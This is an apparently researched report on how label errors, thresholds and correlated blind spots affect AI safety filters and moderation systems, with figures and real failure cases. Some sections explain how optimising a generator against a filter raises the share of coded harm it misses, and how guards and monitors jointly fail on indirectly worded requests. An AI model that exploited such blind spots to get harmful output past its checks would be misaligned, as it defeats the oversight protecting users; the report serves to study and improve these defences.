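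Zhang and colleagues showed that different error rates can produce the same noisy data. To tell these rates apart, they assume a particular relationship between an item's features and its class. Their method starts with a guess at the error rates and a rough classifier, and uses both to calculate how likely each item is to be truly harmful, given its features and label. It then uses those probabilities to update the error rates and the classifier, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

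The comparison of methods used artificial data with 1,000 items under each label, 5% of them mislabeled, and set a 5% limit on the more serious error. That error counts as a miss in the table.

| Method | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the noise | 1.1% | 53.4% |
| Yao and colleagues, cautious error rates | 1.0% | 56.7% |
| Yao and colleagues, exact error rates | 2.7% | 39.8% |
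| Zhang and colleagues | 5.1% | 27.8% |

Using cautious error rates worked no better than ignoring the noise. The newer method cut false alarms by almost half, but its average miss rate was slightly above the limit. On data that didn't fit its assumption, the miss rate reached 6.2%. Its guarantee allows the miss rate to exceed the limit by an amount that shrinks with 1/√n, where n is the size of the set, so the guarantee is weakest for small sets. All these methods also assume that labellers are equally likely to mislabel every item in a class, so none can bring the miss rate below the minimum set by consistent labelling errors.

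For a set of a few hundred labels, rechecking the labels usually makes more sense than correcting the training. Even a rough estimate of *a* requires experts to review about 100 harmful items, and a small set may not contain many more than that. Once experts have reviewed them, the developer can train on the corrected labels.

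## How do a filter's errors reach what the generator produces?

When a filter checks finished output, every miss reaches a user. The share of released items that are harmful depends on the base rate p, the miss rate m and the false alarm rate f:

harmful share after filtering = pm / [pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the harm the filter misses, and the denominator is everything it releases. With p = 1%, m = 5% and f = 1%, the share is 0.05%. If m rises to 50%, the share rises to 0.51%. When harm and false alarms are both rare, the share is close to pm, so halving the miss rate helps about as much as halving the rate at which the generator produces harm. False alarms raise the share slightly because they remove harmless items from what users see.

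*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) gives a more realistic base rate. Of the 41,944 responses it examined from seven models, 1,535 (3.7%) were harmful. Meta's own test of the guard model Llama Guard 4, quoted in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), found a miss rate of 31% and a false alarm rate of 11%. A filter with those error rates would release 476 of the harmful responses and about 36,000 harmless ones, cutting the harmful share from 3.7% to 1.3%. It would also block about 4,400 harmless responses.

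For a guard that checks requests, the miss rate that matters is the one on requests the generator would answer, because missing a request the generator would refuse does no harm. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) used a language model to rewrite 647 harmful requests so that each had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. The generator, Gemma-4-31B-IT, answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones.

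The guards were weakest on the same indirect wording. With thresholds that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts, Llama Guard 3 caught 94% of the blunt requests and 15% of the indirect ones. Qwen3Guard caught 40% of all the indirect requests but only 26% of those that Gemma answered, so the miss rate relevant to Gemma's output was 74% rather than 60%.

Blocking a harmful request can also prevent a good answer. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a small version of Llama Guard 3 correctly identified and blocked over 98% of harmful medical queries. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been handling most of these queries well, and blocking them cut its score for safe and clinically helpful responses from 96.2% to 1.3%.

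### Trying again until something passes

When a filter rejects an output, a product can have the generator try again until one passes, instead of showing an error message. The nonprofit Redwood Research did this with a filter for injuries in stories. This resampling keeps the relative frequencies of the outputs that can pass the same, so any kind of harm the filter never catches makes up a larger share of the final answers than of the generator's unfiltered outputs.

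Suppose that, for a certain prompt, 80% of outputs are openly harmful, 5% are harmful in coded language and 15% are harmless. The filter catches all the open harm and none of the coded harm. If the system resamples whenever the filter blocks an output, 5 of every 20 accepted outputs are coded harm, so its share rises from 5% to 25%, although total harm falls from 85% to 25%. In general, a kind of harm that the filter never catches rises from a share s to s/(1 − b), where b is the share of outputs the filter blocks. The increase is tiny when b is 2%, but large for prompts where the filter blocks nearly everything.

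Choosing the output with the best score has a stronger effect. Suppose coded harm makes up 1% of outputs, and the filter mistakenly scores it as safer than anything else. If the generator makes 100 outputs and the product shows the one the filter scores as safest, users see coded harm 63% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of the 100 outputs contains it.

A developer can also train the generator to get high safety scores. The usual method, reinforcement learning, rewards those scores and penalises the generator for drifting from its original output probabilities. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the ideal result multiplies each output's original probability by e^(score/λ) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If ordinary harmless text scores 0.9, coded harm scores 1.0 and λ is 0.02, training multiplies the odds of coded harm relative to harmless text by e⁵, or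 about 148. Coded harm that made up 1% of outputs before training would then make up about 60%.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this problem in models that score how good an answer is. A "gold" model, used in place of people, provided the labels for training a second scoring model, the proxy. The researchers then optimised generators against the proxy, by picking the best of n outputs and by reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold model. The labels used to train the proxy were correct by definition, so label noise can't explain its errors.

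The gold score rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued. For best-of-n, the gain followed

gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the outputs have moved from the original generator's, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), and beyond α/β the outputs are worse than with no optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a similar rise and fall in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate scoring model. Larger generators produced better answers overall, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for them as for smaller ones.

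OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes optimisation against a real safety filter. If a classifier flags an image as "racy", meaning that it may contain nudity or sexual content, the system runs the prompt again and uses the same classifier to steer the new image away from anything that might trigger it. On prompts chosen because they could produce racy images unintentionally, the rate of such images fell to 0.7%. But OpenAI's evaluations also relied on output classifiers, so this figure may leave out racy images that the classifiers missed.

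### When a filter chooses the training data

If a filter selects the generator's training data, its false alarms can affect outputs that have nothing to do with harm. This happened with DALL·E 2, when OpenAI's filters for violent and sexual images removed about 5% of the training data, most of it harmless. OpenAI had set the thresholds to avoid misses because it could train the generator on more data later, but removing what the generator had already learned would be much harder.

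To find out what the filters had removed, OpenAI compared how often words appeared in the captions of the original and filtered datasets. After filtering, "woman" appeared 14% less often and "man" only 6% less often. The likely reasons, according to OpenAI, were that the original images may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men and that the classifiers may have been biased.

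OpenAI saw the effect when it compared two versions of GLIDE, its earlier image generator, one trained on the original data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first version produced more men than women, and the second produced almost exclusively men.

The shift in overall word counts seems too small to explain such a large change. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common before filtering, the filter would have reduced "woman" from 50% to 48% of their combined uses. The losses may have been much larger among images relevant to that prompt, or training may have amplified a small imbalance. OpenAI doesn't report enough to tell.

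To repair the data, OpenAI gave more weight to the kinds of image that the filter had thinned out. In its illustration, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. To find such groups automatically, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and used this weight:

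weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered set, that image gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier simple. A perfect one would have learned the filter's exact rule and given every surviving image the same weight, which would have corrected nothing. A simpler one recognises broad categories from which the filter has removed many images, and raises the weight of the images that remain.

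After reweighting, the 14% loss shrank to 1% and the 6% loss became a 1% gain. The retrained generator's images for the affected prompts were also much closer to those of the unfiltered version. However, the unfiltered version already favoured men for "a ceo", which reweighting was not meant to fix. Reweighting also can't restore a kind of image that the filter removed completely.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This left more data for training and reduced the model's bias against generating images of women.

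Misses in a data filter affect the generator's output less directly, because the generator learns from all the documents that remain. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models with 6.9 billion parameters from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to compile a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from papers that experts had selected. If a document contained at least two of these terms, the filter either removed it immediately or passed it to a classifier for a second check.

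On a test set of labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of those it flagged were relevant. The classifier was meant to keep the harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged. O'Brien and colleagues set its threshold at 0.0105, far below the usual 0.5, to avoid missing relevant ones. The table shows results with these filters applied in the main training run and in a shorter final stage. The weapon-related score averages two types of test, on which guessing would give about 25%.

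| Main training | Final stage | Weapon-related biology | General knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |

All the filters brought the models' scores for dangerous knowledge most of the way down to the level of guessing, and the choice of filter made little difference. In the final stage, the blocklist alone removed 9.4% of documents, compared with 5.0% when the classifier could restore some of those it flagged. The extra removals lowered the weapon-related score by only half a point. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so this kind of filtering doesn't replace an output filter.

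O'Brien and colleagues suspect that data filtering can stop a model from learning precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not from picking up tendencies such as toxic language.

Rathi and Radford tested how much errors weaken a data filter, measuring its strength by how much more computing power a model needs to learn medicine from the filtered data. For their largest model, filtering tokens raised the requirement about 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for filtering whole documents. They then randomly flipped some decisions of their best token classifier, which already disagreed with 11% of the reference labels. Flipping one in ten would raise that error rate to about 19%. The first extra errors weakened the filter most.

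Lowering the threshold can compensate for a poor classifier. It removes nearly all the medical text along with a lot of other text, but a large enough model can still learn other subjects from what is left. Rathi and Radford found that this worked, though the most aggressive filters also made their models worse at non-medical text.

### Filters that label data for other filters

A filter's errors can also spread through the labels it supplies to another filter. To label images for DALL·E 3's racy-image classifier, OpenAI first ran a text filter on their prompts and marked every image from a flagged prompt as unsafe. But unsafe prompts often produced harmless images, and the wrong labels made the image classifier worse.

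Language models have the same problem. In the study of 41,944 responses, only 509 of the 6,000 prompts drew a harmful response from at least one of the seven models, and 18 drew one from all seven. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* found that labels on prompts agreed only weakly with labels on the exchanges, mostly because models responded safely to malicious prompts. A response filter trained on prompt labels would therefore learn to block many refusals.

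OpenAI cleaned its image labels with a Microsoft service that scores images directly. It didn't trust the service's yes-or-no decisions, so people checked 1,024 images with a range of scores to find a better threshold for relabelling. Later versions added more cleaned images, then artificial ones in which a small racy area replaced part of a harmless picture. The table shows AUC on images from an early trial of DALL·E 3, the number of racy images caught in a set of 64 hard ones, and the false alarm rate on another test.

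| Training data | AUC, early trial | Hard images caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels mostly from prompts | 73.9% | 7 of 64 | 16.9% |
| Labels cleaned | 81.1% | 24 of 64 | 9.6% |
| More cleaned images | 82.6% | 31 of 64 | 10.6% |
| Artificial images added | 85.1% | 41 of 64 | 10.4% |

Correcting the labels more than tripled the number of hard images caught and also cut false alarms by over 40%.

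A student filter can be better than the teacher that labelled its data if the teacher's errors are scattered. Suppose a teacher misses 30% of open threats and 60% of threats in slang, with no pattern within either kind. The student learns to give scores of about 0.7 to open threats and 0.4 to threats in slang. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches every open threat but misses every threat in slang. If the two kinds are equally common, the student misses 50% of threats overall, compared with 45% for the teacher.

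The student has corrected one kind of error and made the other worse. If it then labels data for a third filter, it will label all the slang harmless, and the third filter will have no correct labels for slang to learn from. Passing on scores instead of yes-or-no labels would preserve the 0.4, so a later developer could still catch the slang by lowering the threshold.

Rathi and Radford trained weak classifiers, the teachers, on a model with 13 million parameters, then used their labels to train a student classifier on a model with 224 million. The student did better than its teacher at labeling individual tokens but consistently worse at labeling whole documents. One possible reason is that each document contains many tokens, so the token classifier had far more examples over which to average out errors.

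Token classifiers also did only slightly worse when trained on deliberately crude labels instead of token-by-token ones. Each token took the label of the sentence or document it came from, so many ordinary words in medical texts were labelled medical. Those words also appear in non-medical texts, which probably helped the classifiers to discount them.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) compared several data filters on held-out labels from GPT-4o-mini, a test that can't reveal mistakes the filters share with that model.

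### Stacked filters and shared blind spots

Developers often use several filters, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If a system blocks anything that either of two filters flags, and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a harmful item is m₁m₂. With miss rates of 10% and 5%, that is 0.5%. But if the better filter's misses are all among the weaker one's, the combined miss rate is 5%, and the weaker filter adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for everything in between:

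both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the two filters' errors, and it is zero if the errors are independent. Training both filters on the same labels can make ρ large. Suppose the labellers marked as harmless a new slang that accounts for 4% of all harm. Both filters then miss that 4%, even if their other misses are independent.

| Overlap between misses of 10% and 5% | Missed by both, out of 1,000 harmful items |
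|---|---|
| Independent | 5 |
| Correlation of 0.26 | 22 |
| Correlation of 0.36 | 29 |
| Same 4% of harm missed, otherwise independent | 41 |
| All of the better filter's misses shared | 50 |

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 language models on true and false statements. They used simple classifiers to predict from each model's internal numbers whether a statement was true. The classifiers' errors had an average correlation of 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families.

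Even so, mixing families hardly reduced the rate at which both classifiers accepted false statements, which was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, the rate was slightly higher across families. Differences in accuracy between models mattered more, so a developer choosing a second filter should consider its miss rate as well as its model family.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate, had the same developer or used the same basic architecture.

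Shared errors also limit the juries of language models that label training data. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes are worth roughly

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, and all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. Adding judges can't raise the value above 1/ρ, which is about five independent votes for the first jury and fewer than three for the second.

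Guard models with different policies may share fewer errors. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) ran three guard models on the same responses to harmful questions. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard agreed with a kappa of 0.66, while ShieldGemma's agreement with each was just under 0.5. ShieldGemma, which they had asked to check only for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, flagged 0.2% of responses to questions about fraud, while the other two flagged about 15%. For questions about chemical weapons, it flagged twice as many responses as Llama Guard. The guards differ in sensitivity, but these figures don't show which of them is right.

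Karne tested whether stacking filters catches more harm, using four text guards and three monitors that read the generator's internal numbers. The test focused on 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. In 15 of the 21 pairs that these seven filters form, both filters missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

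| Monitors | False alarm rate | Requests missed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single guard | 1% | 153 |
| Best pair, blocking if either flags | 1.8% | 108 |
| Best single guard, looser threshold | 1.8% | 116 |
| All seven together | 1% | 184 |

Loosening the single guard's threshold prevented 37 of the 45 misses that adding a second monitor seemed to prevent, with the same number of false alarms. With the total false alarm rate held at 1%, no pair that blocked whenever either monitor flagged something beat the best guard alone. Averaging two monitors' scores did better for only one pair, which had 133 misses.

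Karne traced the overlap to wording. The monitors and the generator all relied on explicit language to recognise harm, so they all failed on indirect requests. Training Qwen3Guard on all three wordings of each harmful request, with every version labelled unsafe, raised the share it caught of the requests Gemma answered from 24% to 98%. Training on the same data without the rewordings raised it to only 42%. The rewordings also caused more false alarms on harmless text. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings reduced the false alarms, and the guard still caught 89% of the harmful requests Gemma answered.

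## Which real filter failures have been traced to their labels?

A filter may block a harmless message because its labels were wrong, there were too few of them, they didn't cover that kind of content, or the threshold was badly placed. The mistake looks the same in each case, so finding the cause takes a further test. If correcting the labels and retraining removes the error, the labels were wrong. If the labels are correct but adding a missing kind of example helps, the training data had a gap. If the filter already scores harmful items above harmless ones, moving the threshold is enough. Few published accounts include such a test. Many give only the developer's explanation, which is still some evidence because the developer can see the training data.

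### Phrases that a filter learned as hateful

When Markov and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation filter, they found that it could score the phrase "all immigrants" as hate. The phrase appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of them hateful. The labels seem to have been correct. One of the four harmless examples was a warning that people who threaten to kill immigrants go to jail. But the ideal score from a filter that relied on the phrase alone would be 17/21, or 0.81. Other researchers had written the collection these examples came from to test hate speech filters, which may be why the collection had so few ordinary sentences about immigrants.

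Markov and colleagues say only that this imbalance is "possibly" the cause, and they don't report retraining the filter without those examples. They also found that earlier versions confidently classified "black women." as hateful, and that the "#" symbol raised hate scores, probably because many of the hateful training examples were short tweets.

To repair the filter, they added the 69,000 template-made examples described earlier, which pair insults about groups of people with the same insults about objects. Later they added 60,000 labelled examples from OpenAI's traffic. The table shows the AUPRC on real traffic after each step.

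| Training data | Hate | Threatening hate | Self-harm | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.393 | 0.063 | 0.165 |
| With 69,000 constructed examples | 0.551 | 0.570 | 0.086 | 0.093 |
| With 60,000 examples from traffic | 0.843 | 0.851 | 0.621 | 0.443 |

The constructed examples improved the filter's score on hate, which suggests that it had lacked harmless uses of these words. The examples from traffic helped even more. The first version had learned from unsuitable public texts. Most were much shorter than what OpenAI's customers sent, and some had labels based on other definitions of harm.

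These scores measure how well the filter ranks all content, not whether it stopped flagging "black women." According to Markov and colleagues, the constructed examples reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. The word "gay" could still raise the hate score, and "her" could raise the score for sexual content.

### Labels that penalise a dialect

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues studied two sets of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled and that researchers often use to train filters. The more a tweet's wording suggested African American English, a variety of English common among Black Americans, the more likely the crowdworkers were to have labelled it offensive or abusive. The correlation was 0.42 in one set and 0.35 in the other.

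Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each set and measured how often it wrongly applied the same label to other tweets.

| Training set and label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The classifiers did more than copy the crowdworkers' judgments, because the crowdworkers hadn't given these tweets that label. The way researchers collected the smaller set probably contributed. They searched for tweets using terms from a database of hate speech, and crowdworkers labelled only 17% of the results as neither hateful nor offensive, so the training data contained few harmless tweets with those terms. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) argues that a classifier could learn to associate the dialect with abuse even from perfect labels.

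To find out whether the labels were wrong too, Sap and colleagues had new crowdworkers judge 1,351 of the tweets. One group saw only the text, a second also saw the likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. When asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, the first group answered "yes" 42.5% of the time, the second 33.1% and the third 30.1%.

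This is good evidence that labellers judged the tweets more harshly when they lacked information about the dialect. The experiment doesn't give an error rate, because some people may have answered leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. Sap and colleagues also didn't train a classifier on the new labels, so it can't show how many false alarms better labels would prevent. OpenAI did retrain its racy-image classifier for DALL·E 3 on corrected labels, and the classifier improved.

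*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same bias in classifiers trained on five sets of tweets. With each set, the classifiers tended to predict abuse substantially more often in African American English than in standard American English.

*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) examined whether the bias came from the labellers. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist. The labellers' race made no difference to these ratings, so recruiting a more diverse group might not solve the problem by itself.

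The bias also appeared in Perspective, a commercial filter from Google's sister company Jigsaw. Sap and colleagues report that it gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95%, but scored "I saw him yesterday" below 10%.

### An audit of five commercial services

Websites that don't build their own filter can send text to a commercial service, which returns a score. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited five such services with about five million queries in 2024. They used four English datasets in which people or models had marked each text as hateful or harmless.

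The table covers the three datasets of human-written text. Civil Comments has longer comments, HateXplain has short posts with open hate, and SBIC focuses on stereotypes and implied hate. Each cell gives the share of harmless texts flagged, then the share of hateful texts missed.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% |
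| Google Natural Language | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% |

Every service flagged more than 40% of the harmless posts in HateXplain. OpenAI and Perspective missed over half of the hateful texts in SBIC. Perspective did much better on Civil Comments, a dataset published by its own developer, Jigsaw.

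Hartmann and colleagues tested which words affected the scores by replacing words for majority groups with words for minorities and leaving the rest of each sentence unchanged. Using "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on average. They also masked individual words in texts that the services had misjudged, and found that words such as "gay" and "jews" had pushed harmless texts towards "hate", while "lucky" and "health" had pushed hateful texts towards "harmless".

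Two of the researchers then sorted 928 false alarms by type. Neutral sentences that mentioned a group made up from 6% of false alarms for Perspective to 27% for Microsoft. Dialect accounted for 1% to 7%, so the problem that Sap and colleagues described still existed in 2024.

Hartmann and colleagues suspect the cause is that most of the services' training examples containing "gay" were hateful. The HateXplain dataset has a similar imbalance, since 85% of its sentences with neutral words for minority groups are labelled "hate". *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which words for identities became false signs of toxicity when they appeared too often in abusive training examples. Hartmann's explanation is plausible, but an outside audit can't confirm it because the services don't disclose enough about their training data.

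The audit offers some evidence that a new threshold would help Perspective a lot and Google hardly at all on the fourth dataset, ToxiGen. This dataset consists largely of machine-written statements with subtle prejudice. Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones, for an accuracy of 61.6%. Its AUC was 82.9%, so it usually gave hateful statements higher scores than harmless ones. If the scores of each class follow a bell curve of the same width, a better threshold could raise its accuracy to about 75%. Under the same assumption, Google's AUC of 65.0% would allow an accuracy of only about 61%, and its actual accuracy was already 62.7%.

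Some of the services' measured errors are mistakes in the test labels, as in the dataset audits described earlier. When the researchers reread samples, they judged 2% to 13% of the false alarms to be hateful after all and 7% to 12% of the misses to be harmless.

### Footage and languages that filters hadn't learned

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook. The company's automatic systems didn't detect the video. Facebook explained in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) that its filters needed "many thousands of examples" of a given kind of content, and that it had plenty of examples of graphic violence but few recordings like this one. A Facebook policy director later told British lawmakers that the system had struggled because the attacker filmed from his own point of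 view (*Facebook's AI missed Christchurch shooting videos filmed in first-person*, Engadget, 2019).

Facebook couldn't simply lower the threshold. Rosen warned that if the filter flagged thousands of live-streamed video games, reviewers could miss a real attack. The filter therefore had to learn from its labels to tell real shootings from harmless footage that looks similar.

Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever* describes an internal document that supports the company's explanation. The classifier for graphic violence had given the video a fairly low score. Facebook then collected police body camera footage, military videos, and footage of recreational shooting and simulations. Its systems had been able to detect violations only after five minutes of a broadcast, but afterwards they could flag a live-streamed shooting in about 12 seconds.

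This is close to a test of adding a missing kind of example, but Facebook improved one of its detection tools at the same time, so the new footage may not be the only cause of the better results. Gizmodo also mentions two later shootings on Facebook Live that the company's systems missed.

The early version of HaloGuard that rated Chinese small talk as unsafe had a similar gap in its training data, which lacked translations of harmless prompts.

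A filter's labels can also leave out an entire language. The consultancy BSR reviewed how Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew posts during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. BSR, which had access to internal data, concluded that Meta had left up more violating content in Hebrew than in Arabic, largely because it lacked a Hebrew classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking staff.

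Meta initially had no Hebrew classifier, but by September 2023 it said it had a working one. According to the Middle East Institute, Meta admitted internally after the Hamas attack on 7 October that it hadn't used the classifier on Instagram comments because it didn't have enough data.

BSR suspected that the Arabic labels were wrong. Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content, relative to the number of users. BSR thought the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, which is less common than some others. The training labels came from human reviewers' decisions. Many reviewers may not have understood the dialect, in which case the classifier would have learned their mistakes.

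BSR presented this as a possible cause for Meta to investigate and didn't publish error rates by dialect. US laws on foreign terrorist organisations, and the Meta policy that incorporates them, also affected Palestinian users more than others, so some of the removals had nothing to do with labels. Meta (2025) reported that since November 2024 it had sent Arabic posts to reviewers likely to understand the dialect used. It expected this to reduce errors but gave no measurements.

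These cases involve older kinds of classifier. A Meta official told Jewish Insider (2026) that the company's earlier systems needed "a ton of data" on both content that breaks a rule and content that doesn't, while newer language models can judge context. Small gaps in the labels should therefore do less damage to filters built on language models, although the gap in HaloGuard's labels still mattered, and HaloGuard is built on one.

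### Failures blamed on the threshold

After the attack of 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the threshold at which it automatically removed graphic content from Israel and Gaza. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that this made wrongful removals more likely. In one case, Meta removed a video of the aftermath of a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, then rejected the user's appeal, both based on a classifier's score and without human review.

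Meta lowered the threshold, and the Board wrote that this "may have" worsened the problem. It is unclear from the Board's wording whether this video would have stayed up under the old threshold.

Meta also made its filters for hostile comments stricter in the Palestinian territories than elsewhere, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023). The newspaper reported that the company's tools had performed poorly on Palestinian Arabic. A stricter threshold can be especially harmful there, because a filter that handles a dialect badly may already give harmless posts high scores.

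A threshold can also be too lenient. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes shown content its safeguards should have blocked in sensitive conversations. It said this usually happened because the classifier underestimated the content's severity, and that OpenAI was adjusting the thresholds.

This is weak evidence that the threshold was the original cause. Every item a filter misses scores below the threshold, so the explanation leaves open why the scores were low. Labellers could have underestimated the same kind of content, the training set could have lacked examples, or the filter could have lacked context. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes later updates to help ChatGPT notice risks that emerge gradually. If a message looks harmless without the rest of the conversation,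 lowering the threshold enough to catch it would also block many ordinary messages.

Other reports of harmful chatbot answers give no evidence about a filter. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that some users received dangerous instructions. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. That concerns how often the generator refused, not how a safety filter was trained or set, so the count below excludes this case.

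### How many cases fall under each cause

There is at least some evidence of what caused ten of the failures. In one of them, the DALL·E 2 data filter removed many harmless images because its threshold was deliberately cautious. The commercial services are not in the table because the auditors could only infer why they failed.

| Failure | Main cause | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 racy-image classifier | Wrong labels | Strong: correcting the labels improved it |
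| African American English | Wrong labels | Moderate: an experiment changed the labels, without retraining |
| Palestinian Arabic on Meta's platforms | Wrong labels | Weak: outside reviewers thought it likely |
| Hebrew comments on Instagram | Too few labels | Moderate: reported internal admission of too little data |
| "All immigrants" and similar phrases | Content left out | Moderate: count of examples and a partial repair |
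| Christchurch video | Content left out | Moderate: faster detection after adding footage |
| HaloGuard on Chinese small talk | Content left out | Moderate: developers found the missing translations |
| DALL·E 2 data filter | Threshold | Strong: OpenAI chose it to avoid misses |
| Al-Shifa video | Threshold | Weak: "may have" contributed |
| ChatGPT in sensitive conversations | Threshold | Weak: company statement without data |

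Wrong labels, missing content and thresholds account for three cases each, and too few labels for one. Several cases could go under more than one heading. The dialect bias also reflects how researchers collected the tweets, and the Hebrew classifier lacked data because Meta had left out the whole language.

The count is weak evidence of how common each cause is, because published failures are a biased sample. Eight of the ten cases come from OpenAI or Meta. OpenAI described several of its own mistakes, usually along with a fix, while much of the evidence about Meta comes from outside reviewers, journalists and a leaked document. None of the ten cases involves instructions for making weapons, where developers have good reason to keep a filter's weaknesses secret.

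Failures caused by wrong labels are probably underrepresented too. A company knows where it set its threshold, but to prove that labels caused a failure, it has to relabel the data and retrain the filter. If the test labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels, the filter will appear to work, so nobody will investigate.

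## How many labels does it take to show that a filter works?

A few hundred labels can be enough to train a useful filter, but showing that it misses almost no harmful outputs can require testing it on thousands of them. A team may have to label hundreds of thousands of outputs to find that many.

### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a team tests a filter on n harmful items, drawn at random from the harm that the filter will face. If its miss rate is m, it catches all of them with probability (1 − m)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−mn) when m is small. After a perfect score, the team can rule out, with 95% confidence, any miss rate that would produce such a score less than 5% of the time. Since e^(−3) is about 5%, the highest miss rate that remains possible is

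m = 3/n

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who want to know how common a complication could be when they haven't seen one yet. They state the rule for n above 30.

A team therefore needs about 3,000 harmful items and no misses to show that m is below 0.1%. With one miss it needs about 4,700 items, and with two it needs about 6,300. The filter's true miss rate also has to be well below 0.1% for the filter to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is 0.05%, the filter will catch all 3,000 items only 22% of the time.

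The learning-theory estimate for training the 20-feature filter to a 5% miss rate was about 350 harmful examples, while 59 are enough to test for that rate. Filters built on pretrained models often need far fewer training labels, but pretraining doesn't reduce the number of test labels needed, because the rule of three doesn't depend on how the filter was built.

The drug-safety review *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 30 of the 3,000 harmful items concern self-harm, catching all 30 shows only that the filter misses less than about 10% of self-harm items.

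Public benchmarks are too small to prove very low miss rates. Artificial Analysis tested guard models on 5,083 prompts from ToxicChat, about 7% of them toxic, and on 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest. A perfect score would show only that the miss rate is below about 0.8% on ToxicChat and about 1.5% on XSTest.

### Finding enough harmful items

If a team labels random outputs, it has to divide the number of harmful items it needs by the base rate.

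| Base rate of harm | Labels to show m below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
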